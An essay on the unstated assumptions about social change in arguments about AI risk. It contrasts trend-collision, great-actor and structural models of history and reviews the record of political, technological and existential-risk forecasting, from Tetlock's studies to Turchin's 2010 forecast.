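# Causal assumptions about social change in arguments about AI risk

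## Three models of how societies change

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually combine technical and social claims. The technical claims concern how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether their developers can control them. The social claims concern whether governments will regulate in time, whether rival firms can slow down together, and whether public alarm would change policy. Prominent examples include the AI 2027 scenario, two arguments that competition leaves no choice, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accounts of a slow loss of human influence, warnings about AI-enabled coups, *AI as Normal Technology* and the essays of Dario Amodei. Some are pessimistic and some optimistic, and they leave many of their causal premises about society unstated.

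People also rely on such premises in ordinary political talk. Samo Burja, an essayist who is developing a "great founder" theory of history, points to the newspapers of November 4th, 2008. Some journalists attributed Barack Obama's victory to his campaign, others to new social media sites, and others to a cultural drift away from George W. Bush's conservatism. Burja calls this kind of background explanation a theory of history and thinks everyone has one, usually without knowing it. People also profess one theory while acting on another, as when someone calls technological progress inevitable but still counts on a few remarkable inventors to bring it about.

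Most social premises in arguments about AI fit one of three models. In a trend-collision model, an outcome happens because separate trends reach certain levels at the same time, so their timing decides the result. In a great-actor model, the choices of one person or a small group decide the outcome, and different people would have produced a different outcome. In a structural model, incentives and institutions produce the outcome regardless of who holds office or the exact timing.

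### Trends that meet

"Trend-collision" is a working label for an old idea. The French mathematician and philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that a chance event is a meeting of independent causal series. Suppose two brothers die in battle on the same day. If they served in the same corps, chance alone does not explain the coincidence, since the younger may well have followed the elder into the army and then into danger. If one was serving on the northern frontier and the other at the foot of the Alps, the coincidence is chance, although each death had ordinary causes. Cournot denied that "chance" is just a name for ignorance. A mind that knew every cause would still find the two series unrelated, and would only be better than people at telling independent series from connected ones. Martin, *Hasard et Histoire*, a study of Cournot's view of history, presents this definition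 as a way out of an old dilemma, in which history is either chaos or the work of some hidden necessity.

The historian J. B. Bury applied this definition to history in his essay "Cleopatra's Nose" (1916). The title comes from Pascal's remark that the face of the world would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. One chain of causes explains Cleopatra's looks and another explains Mark Antony's power in Rome, but neither explains why the two met. Bury took the same approach to the fall of the Western Roman Empire. A review in The Spectator (1923) quotes his verdict that "No general causes can be assigned that made it inevitable." He expected chance to matter less over time, as people gained power over nature and democratic institutions constrained individual statesmen.

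A forecast built on this model has to get each trend right and also the order in which they arrive. If two trends could each reach the decisive level at any time in the same ten years, and nothing else is known about them, a forecaster has about an even chance of picking which comes first. Two trends may also look independent when one is driving the other, a mistake illustrated by Cournot's story of the brothers. For example, public alarm about AI might rise because AI is advancing. The alarm would then be a counter-reaction, meaning a response by publics, firms or governments that slows or reverses the trend that provoked it, and an argument that treats the dates of capability and alarm as unrelated would have the causes wrong.

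### People who decide

The classic defence of the great-actor model is William James's lecture *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), later printed in the *Atlantic Monthly*. James argued that communities change from one generation to the next through the accumulated influence of individuals, "their examples, their initiatives, and their decisions." His opponents, the followers of Herbert Spencer, credited geography, ancestry and circumstance. James granted that everything may in principle depend on everything else, but thought this useless to anyone with a practical question. In his example, a boy throws a stone and kills a sparrow. The Milky Way is among the remote conditions of the sparrow's death, but anyone who goes off to study it will let the boy escape.

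James modeled his own theory on Darwin's. Darwin took variations between animals as given and asked which of them the environment would preserve. James proposed to treat exceptional people in the same way. He thought social theorists could not explain why such people are born, but could study how a society adopts or rejects them and how the ones it adopts then change it. He suggested that England might never have acquired its imperial ideal if Robert Clive had succeeded in shooting himself at Madras. He also thought the Germans would still have been content to seem a nation of spectacled scholars if Bismarck had died in his cradle. But James set limits on what such people could do. Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions, and James Watt could have done nothing in a tribe that had not learned to smelt iron.

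These counterfactuals are assertions, and the one about Bismarck can be disputed. Prussia had a strong army and led a German customs union before he took office, so another minister might have achieved something similar. The philosopher Sidney Hook tried to make the claim more exact in *The Hero in History* (1943). Hook called a person "eventful" if that person's act changed the course of history, and "event-making" if the act also came from unusual intelligence, will or character. The boy with his finger in the dike was only eventful, because anyone standing there could have saved the town. The distinction matters for arguments about AI, which may depend on the head of a laboratory or a government without assuming that this person is exceptional. It is enough that one decision by the person in that position settles the matter, and that another plausible occupant would have decided differently.

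### Incentives and institutions

Montesquieu made the structural counterargument long before James wrote. He argued that if the loss of one battle ruins a state, some general cause had already brought the state to the point where one battle could do so. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov applied the same reasoning to the French Revolution. He argued that if Mirabeau had lived longer, Robespierre had died early, or a bullet had killed the young Bonaparte, individual features of events would have changed but the general trend would have been the same.

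Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a work of historical sociology that compares France, Russia and China, is a clear modern statement of this model. Skocpol rejected explanations that start from the aims of revolutionaries, and quoted with approval the abolitionist Wendell Phillips: "Revolutions are not made; they come." In her account, old monarchies faced military pressure from stronger rivals abroad, while landed classes blocked the reforms that might have met it. The state broke down, and where peasants had the means to revolt, revolution followed. Even this explanation involves a collision, because it requires foreign pressure and peasant unrest to coincide although they had partly separate origins.

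The word "structural" has a related but narrower use in writing about AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's distinction between misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is deliberate harm, an accident is a fault that makes a system behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and a structural risk comes from how AI "shapes the broader environment". This distinction classifies dangers but does not specify who or what causes them. One of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's examples fits the structural model as defined here. If the United States and China believe that they are in an AI arms race, that belief can discourage cooperation and safety precautions, and it puts pressure on any government in either country.

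### The sorting test

To find out which model a premise belongs to, an analyst can change one thing at a time and ask whether the predicted outcome changes with it:

- Replace the people in charge with others who could realistically have held their positions.
- Move the date of one trend by a few years and leave the others where they are.
- Change the incentives or the institutions and keep the same people.

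A great-actor premise would fail only with different people involved, and a trend-collision premise would fail only if an event came earlier or later. A structural premise would hold despite either change but fail if incentives changed.

The answers depend on how precisely the analyst describes the outcome. Plekhanov conceded that without Napoleon, Louis-Philippe might have come to the throne in 1820 instead of 1830. He counted that as the same outcome, but someone explaining which regime France had in 1825 would count it as a different one. The analyst therefore has to fix the description before the test starts, or a defender of any model can rescue it by redescribing what happened.

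Real arguments mix the models, so it makes little sense to sort a whole book or scenario into one of them. An author may describe a structural race between firms, then a collision between the pace of the race and the pace of legislation, and then a president who makes the final choice. The test therefore applies to one premise at a time. This also guards against a habit Burja describes, in which people avoid explaining awkward facts by switching to another theory.

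### The collapse of the Soviet Union

The dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991 illustrates the test. A structural explanation begins with the planned economy. A factory manager who beat one year's target usually received a higher one the next, so managers hid capacity and avoided risky innovation, whoever ran the ministry. The federation also consisted of fifteen republics, each with its own borders, government and formal right to secede. If central authority weakened, local leaders already had most of what an independent state needs.

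A great-actor explanation begins in March 1985, when the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev as party leader. The political scientist Archie Brown made the fullest case for Gorbachev's importance in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996). Gorbachev loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and declined to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. His older rival Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, would probably have done none of this. Boris Yeltsin also matters in this explanation because he built up the Russian republic against the Soviet centre.

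A trend-collision explanation would naturally start with oil. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the Soviet Union collapsed, stressed in *Collapse of an Empire* that the Soviet Union had come to pay for imported grain with oil exports. Saudi Arabia raised its output from late 1985, and in 1986 the price of oil fell by more than half. Oil revenue ran short just as Gorbachev's reforms were weakening the party's control and national movements were growing in the Baltic republics and the Caucasus.

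If Grishin had been in charge and nothing else had changed, the union would very likely have survived 1991, perhaps poorer and more repressive. If instead oil prices had not fallen until 1996, Gorbachev would have had several more years of imports to keep the shops supplied, and the outcome is uncertain. If instead managers had had better incentives and there had been no ethnic republics, it is hard to see how the state would have broken up along the same lines. So the sudden end of the union in 1991 depended on all three factors to some degree. The Soviet system would still have fallen further behind the West with a different leader or a later fall in oil prices, and only better incentives might have prevented that.

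The case also shows how to check whether causes were independent. Saudi oil policy had nothing to do with the choice of Gorbachev, so it was chance, in Cournot's sense, that the two coincided. The national movements were not independent of his selection, since they grew partly because he had made it safer to organise. Another historian could dispute any of these judgements, because nobody can rerun 1985.

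### Hidden and load-bearing assumptions

An assumption is hidden when an argument depends on it but the text does not state it. One example is the argument that the Soviet state was bound to fall because its economy was failing. The conclusion follows only if a state with a failing economy cannot hold on by force and rationing. That assumption looks doubtful, because Cuba and North Korea both went through severe economic crises in the 1990s and their ruling parties stayed in power.

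The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners first list a plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force significant changes to the plan, and ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could overturn them within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are events to watch for as early warnings, and prepare actions to protect the assumption or to cope if it fails.

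The method also applies to arguments, with the conclusion in place of the plan. A load-bearing assumption is then a premise whose failure would greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a disaster at 40% if governments fail to agree on a treaty and at 5% if they succeed. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that they will fail. If the figures were 40% and 35%, it would depend very little on that assumption, however much space the analyst gave it. How much an assumption matters is also separate from whether it is stated openly.

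### Scoring a forecast

To judge whether a social premise is plausible, it helps to know how often similar things have happened. This is the base rate: how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. A simple benchmark is a forecast made by rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", and it gives other forecasts something to beat. The usual measure for comparing them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version also counted the "no" side of each question, which doubles these numbers.)

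Imagine five governments, one of which falls within the year. In the past, one government in five has fallen in a typical year.

| Forecast | The government that falls | The four that survive | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 70% | 40%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.056 |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% each | 0.16 |
| "Nothing changes" | 0% | 0% each | 0.20 |
| Bold forecaster | 10% | 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.33 |

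The bold forecaster named the wrong government with great confidence and scored worse than either rule. Because errors are squared, one confident mistake worsens the score more than several mild ones.

Five questions are too few to show who has skill. Cournot showed that, in repeated independent trials, halving the margin of chance error takes four times as many trials, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A single event is even weaker evidence. Someone who in 1985 gave the Soviet Union a 10% chance of dissolving by the end of 1991 would get a poor score on that question, 0.81, but the estimate might have been reasonable. Most large claims about AI concern events that can happen only once, and people can dispute even which past cases are comparable.

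## How well experts and crowds forecast politics

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared people's forecasts on ordinary political questions with simple benchmarks. The best-known results come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and people often misquote them.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005) compared experts' predictions with those of well-informed lay people and with simple extrapolation from current trends. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 people. In the basic format, which Jason Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, an expert rated the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For example, a government might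 lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might fall below, within or above a given band.

The questions were about events one to 25 years ahead. But Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting, points out that only a few 10-year forecasts and no 25-year forecasts had come due by 2005. The book's results are therefore mostly about forecasts of one to five years.

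*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock 2011) reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than rules that predicted more of the same. Journalists and politicians misreported this as experts doing no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Random guessing can be much easier to beat than extrapolation. Suppose leaders of a certain kind of country keep office in nine years out of ten. A forecaster who always gives them a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and one who always says 90% averages 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 does far better than random guessing but worse than someone who knows only the base rate. In Tetlock's data the margins were much narrower, but the order was the same. Experts had trouble beating base rates on leader turnover, policy changes and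 economic indicators, and specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

The average also combines two groups of experts who performed differently. Gardner and Tetlock call one group "hedgehogs". They applied a single big idea to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible, and random guessing would have beaten them soundly. The "foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more, beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much, and formal statistical models were more accurate than either group.

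The study may have been hard on experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were difficult and the answer options few, which helps a chimp guessing at random. Experts got no credit for knowing that an economy would not grow by a million per cent, because that was not an answer option. Collins replies that extrapolation is the proper baseline, and that experts did poorly against it. Tetlock and Mellers also stress that the project had no public winners and that wary professionals took part only because Tetlock promised them anonymity. The study therefore measured how experts forecast when little depends on their accuracy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock called it "a somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit.

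### The Good Judgment tournaments

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, then funded a forecasting competition, described in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. From 2011 to 2015, five teams assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions, most of which would be settled in one month to one year. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013.

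The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining answers gave the eventual outcome a probability above 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit training, teamwork and recruitment with gains of roughly 10% each, and better statistical methods of combining forecasts with another 35%. The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. Some experts it consulted expected these superforecasters to fall back towards the average, as people who had just been lucky would. They did not, and in the second year their combined forecasts beat IARPA's target for the fourth year.

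So political forecasting is a skill that people can improve at, but the evidence covers short horizons. Open Philanthropy found that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. It also reproduced an unpublished chart from the project showing accuracy by horizon. In that chart, about a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were close to chance at picking the more likely outcome, while superforecasters were still well above it. Most arguments about AI look much further ahead than a year.

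### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The nearest thing to a test over such periods comes from Tetlock's first project. In 1988 and 1997 he asked a few participants for 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results for two questions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The first was whether particular states would declare themselves nuclear powers after at least one verifiable test. The second was whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation, which only the 1997 group considered.

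The samples were very small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 in 1997, eleven were specialists in proliferation and nine in borders. The others were highly educated generalists. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | "Nothing changes" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
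| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasts in the base-rate column had an unfair advantage, because the researchers computed them from what had happened by 2022. People still beat them at every horizon except five years on proliferation. Specialists led on proliferation because they were better at distinguishing states that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that would not. For states that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For states that did not, the figures were 9% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage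 on borders, and for changes that occurred within 25 years their average was slightly lower than the generalists', at 37% against 41%.

Three political scientists wrote commentaries on these results. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that proliferation is technical enough for an attentive newspaper reader to miss things, such as how hard a bomb is to build. Border disputes require less technical knowledge. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reply in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, where they take up Daniel Treisman's idea of "causal regularity". Expertise should help most where causes are regular enough to learn but too subtle for outsiders to notice. To build a bomb, a state needs the means and leaders who think it worthwhile, which is close to a checklist. Borders move for many unrelated reasons, and few people can be expert on Sudan, Quebec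 and the Caucasus at once.

If Treisman is right, it is useful to ask whether a social premise in an argument about AI concerns a regular process. A premise about how a firm responds when a rival cuts prices probably does. But there is no track record of governments responding to a laboratory's announcement of superintelligence, so no one could have learned a regular pattern from it.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. To give forecasters "a fighting chance", they chose slow-moving variables, on which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round down to zero. Of all answers, 65% were zero. They write that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

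The small number of events is a further problem. Only three states on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The specialists' lead depends heavily on how well they judged those three. They also gave Iran an average chance of 52% over 25 years, compared with the generalists' 46%, and Iran had not declared a weapon by 2022. In their reply to the commentaries, Tetlock and colleagues concede that if every question had been as hard as Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

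In the same forecasts, most participants gave higher estimates for longer periods, but those who began at 10% or more usually raised them too little, a mistake that matters for any long-run risk. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period, independently, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25, and a 1% chance each year becomes 63% over a century. The proliferation specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

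### Social scientists in a pandemic year

Tetlock's forecasters mostly judged whether single events would happen. Arguments about AI also depend on gradual changes in public opinion, such as growing alarm or deepening polarisation. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists foresee such changes in two tournaments. Teams forecast up to twelve monthly series for the United States, including support for each party, political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the six months from November 2020.

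The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three mechanical rules: the historical average, a random walk (roughly, last month's value plus a random step) and a straight trend line. In the first tournament, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public over all twelve series. They did better on only four: life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender bias. They beat all three rules on only one series in the first tournament and on five in the second. Their polarisation forecasts in the second tournament were significantly less accurate than the trend line. Support for the two parties was among the hardest series to predict, although its data, from nationally representative polls, were among the best.

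The more accurate teams used past data instead of theory alone and kept their statistical models simple. Teams also did better if they had members who had published on the topic, members from several disciplines, or experience of earlier tournaments. Most of these effects were small, and model complexity and tournament experience each explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. The use of data mattered more. In the first tournament, teams that used data tended to beat the public, while teams that relied on intuition or theory did not. A team's confidence made no difference to its accuracy, and neither did taking account of the pandemic's course.

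The Forecasting Collaborative acknowledge that the timing was unusual. COVID-19 had just arrived, and George Floyd's murder and the protests that followed came soon after the first tournament opened. Many teams started their forecasts near the last few values they had seen, just before many series moved sharply. Many series later drifted back towards their old levels, so the teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, the reverse of the usual pattern. Scientists might do better in calmer times. But the organisers had picked these subjects because researchers already had theories about how disease and isolation affect them, so those theories should have been useful that year.

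### Forecasts about AI and other global risks

The fourth body of evidence includes forecasts about AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions with deadlines ranging from a few years away to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

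Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the outcomes that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
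| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In an earlier exercise, AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes how Jacob Steinhardt tracked their predictions from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers' predictions had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

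Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the 2022 tournament they were too hopeful about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much as they did. The AI questions were about test scores, and people who misjudged how fast models would learn mathematics may or may not misjudge how fast a parliament will act. The surprising AI results are therefore good evidence against slow forecasts of capability, but they provide very little evidence about an argument's assumptions about social change.

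Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that the median beat "nothing changes", and no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

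The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. The two groups disagreed sharply about those risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the scores did not settle the disagreement. This does not show that accuracy is irrelevant, because on many short-run questions the worried and the unworried had given much the same answers, and the outcomes of those questions could not show which side was more accurate.

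### Base rates for an event without precedent

Nobody has a base rate for the arrival of superintelligence. People disagree about what these four studies imply for it, and both sides can cite them.

The case for base rates starts from evidence that simple rules have often matched or beaten subject experts at forecasting. Someone who predicts in detail that governments will respond to AI in ways they usually don't is going against that evidence. The event as a whole may be too new to have a base rate, but many of the steps leading to it have one, since legislatures have faced public alarm before and rivals have negotiated limits on weapons. Tetlock and colleagues describe "meliorists", who think that some long-range forecasting is possible. Meliorists argue that giving good forecasters no weight at all requires certainty that an abrupt break has made the past uninformative, and that people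 who deal in certainties tend to forecast badly.

Sceptics reply that base rates fail when the process behind them changes. Gardner and Tetlock observe that even sophisticated models "work well until they don't", which is why economists miss recessions and political scientists miss revolutions. Their main example is the Arab uprisings of 2011. Analysts knew that the conditions for unrest existed in Tunisia and Egypt, but that had been true for decades, and the sensible forecast for any one year was no change. Then a fruit seller's suicidal protest set off revolts across the region. AI might change the process more deeply than the events behind those revolts did. Past frequencies come from a world in which governments needed human officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and some arguments about AI depend on governments needing these people less.

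A theory of the change may not forecast better than base rates, even though the sceptics are right about how base rates fail. The pandemic broke many trends at once, yet scientists with relevant theories still mostly failed to beat the mechanical rules. Fresh information did help. Forecasts for the same six months were clearly more accurate when made in the autumn of 2020 than in the spring, and newcomers did as well as teams revising earlier work. A person who thinks that AI will overturn the usual pattern of politics therefore has good reason to take a wider range of outcomes seriously, but much less reason to be confident in one particular sequence of events.

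Forecasts of nuclear war show why a good score offers little reassurance about predictions of catastrophe. Tetlock's 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk better or the world was lucky. The Brier score adds to the problem because it barely separates a forecaster who gave a catastrophe 1% from one who gave it 10%. If the catastrophe happens, they score 0.98 and 0.81. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same two forecasters would then score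 4.6 and 2.3, so the penalty for giving 1% is twice as large.

Choosing the comparison class is also difficult, even for events that have happened before. Among the states that Tetlock's team considered plausible candidates for nuclear weapons, about 12% of the forecasts concerned a state that declared itself a nuclear power within the next 25 years. The three newcomers make up 1.5% of the world's 200 or so states, and both figures are correct. One person will compare AI with electricity and computers, another with nuclear weapons, and a third with the arrival of a more capable species, and the base rates for disaster differ enormously between these classes. The forecasting record provides no rule for choosing among them.

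Many claims about AI are also conditional, which makes them harder to score. Poast gives the example of John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved, a condition he stated in a footnote. NATO grew instead, and the western and central European powers stayed at peace with one another. Critics call the forecast a failure, while Poast calls it "actually quite accurate". Poast's verdict seems too generous, because a forecast whose condition never came about has not been tested. A warning that AI will end badly unless governments sign a treaty would also be untested if they signed one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, admit that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

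Finally, someone who wants to rely on a simple benchmark still has to pick one. The choice hardly matters for slow-moving quantities, since "nothing changes" and "the trend continues" give similar forecasts. It matters for AI capability, where the first implies that models will stay about as good as they are now and the second that they will keep improving fast. A forecaster who extends the trend in capability but assumes legislation won't change will predict a widening gap between the two, without any special theory of politics. Another who extends the trend in legislation as well might predict a much smaller gap. Both use simple benchmarks, but they disagree about which parts of society will stay the same as AI improves.

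## How forecasts built on each model have done

Forecasting tournaments score people, who may draw on several theories or none. A smaller body of work ties forecasts or studies of causes to one model of how societies change. This work includes fewer forecasts to score, but it shows more directly what each model gets right.

### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

In 2010 *Nature* printed a letter in which Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had moved into the mathematical study of history, said he expected the 2010s to bring "growing instability" to western Europe and the United States. But political violence in the large Western democracies had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and Steven Pinker was finishing a book on the decline of violence.

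The forecast came from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain early modern revolutions. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the calculation. It produces a "Political Stress Indicator" by multiplying three quantities:

- Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, when more people live in cities, and when more of the population is in its twenties.
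- Elite mobilisation potential rises when members of the elite have lower incomes relative to GDP per head, and when there are more of them for each government post.
- State fiscal distress is the national debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of the public that distrusts the government.

The three terms multiply, so if each rises by half, the indicator more than triples. The elite term includes the square of the elite's size. Let *e* be the size of the elite relative to the population, *w* the wage relative to GDP per head, λ the share of the population in the labour force and *s* the number of government posts per person. Workers receive a fraction λ*w* of GDP and the elite divide the rest, so the elite term is *e*²/(*s*(1 − λ*w*)). A 10% rise in *e* raises it by 21%. In the model, *e* grows whenever wages are below a set level, because low wages leave a larger surplus to support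 people rising into the elite.

Falling wages therefore contribute to two of the three trends, so in Cournot's terms the trends do not meet by chance. But the danger depends on all three being high at the same time, and a delay in one would postpone it, so the forecast mostly fits the trend-collision model despite the theory's name. Turchin and Korotayev also mention a separate cycle of about 50 years, with American peaks of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and another due around 2020. They left it out of the calculation because they expected it to make matters worse without changing the forecast.

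For their retrospective, they counted anti-government demonstrations and riots of more than about 100 people, using an international database that ran to 2018. Both rose roughly tenfold in the United States after 2010, and Britain, France, Italy and Spain had similar rises. The forecast was more accurate than assuming the earlier trend would continue, which would have predicted calm.

It is hard to judge how much credit one such success deserves, because the letter's forecast set no threshold for "instability" and the counts around 2010 were so low that they had little room to fall. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thinks a rise was 90% likely if the theory is right and 50% likely if it is wrong. Seeing the rise should increase the reader's confidence in the theory only to 31%. If Turchin had predicted a tenfold rise, and the reader thought that was still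 90% likely if the theory is right but only 5% likely if it is wrong, seeing it should increase the reader's confidence to 82%.

Several details weaken the case for the theory a little further. Turchin and Korotayev chose demonstrations and riots because revolutions and major government crises are too rare in rich democracies to analyse statistically. That is a sensible reason, but the theory is about collective violence and state breakdown, and peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots five to one after 2010, whereas riots had been more common in the late 1960s. The researchers checked their database against an independent one only up to 2010, so the evidence for the rise after that comes from a single source. The British version of the model dates from 2017, well into the decade it was supposed to predict, and nobody had a full model for France, Italy or Spain. A shock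 that all five countries shared, such as the 2008 financial crisis, might explain the common timing just as well as the theory does.

Turchin and Korotayev reply that the forecast is only one test among many, and list some twenty cases, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring, that researchers have studied with the theory. A crisis did happen in nearly all of them. Britain after 1832 is a partial exception, since the Chartist movement ended without a revolution. The list therefore cannot show how often stress built up without a crisis following. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this branch of research, found 35 works that take the theory as their main subject. Only two set out to test it, and one is the retrospective by Turchin and Korotayev.

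### Trends in the cost of technology

Forecasts of technology costs have a much longer record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors and beer. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates by estimating the trend from the previous five annual changes and extending it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

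Their method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's cost is last year's plus a steady trend and a random shock. Forecasts then go wrong in two ways. Shocks pile up, and the forecaster may have misjudged the trend to begin with. If *m* is the number of annual changes used to estimate the trend and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the technology's own volatility, is

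(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term comes from the shocks and the *τ*²/*m* term from the misjudged trend. With *m* = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. Real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to cluster, but they grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate. The method therefore gives a better estimate of its own likely error than any political forecast in this section does.

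Farmer and Lafond also calculated the probability that one trend overtakes another. In their example, solar panels cost three times as much as a competitor in 2013 but get about 10% cheaper each year, while the competitor's cost stays flat on average. The expected crossing is in 2024. Even if the competitor's cost never moves, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018, 69% in 2029 and 78% in 2033. The crossing date is uncertain by well over a decade, although both trends are simple and one has 33 years of data behind it. Most arguments about AI and politics involve at least one trend with much worse data.

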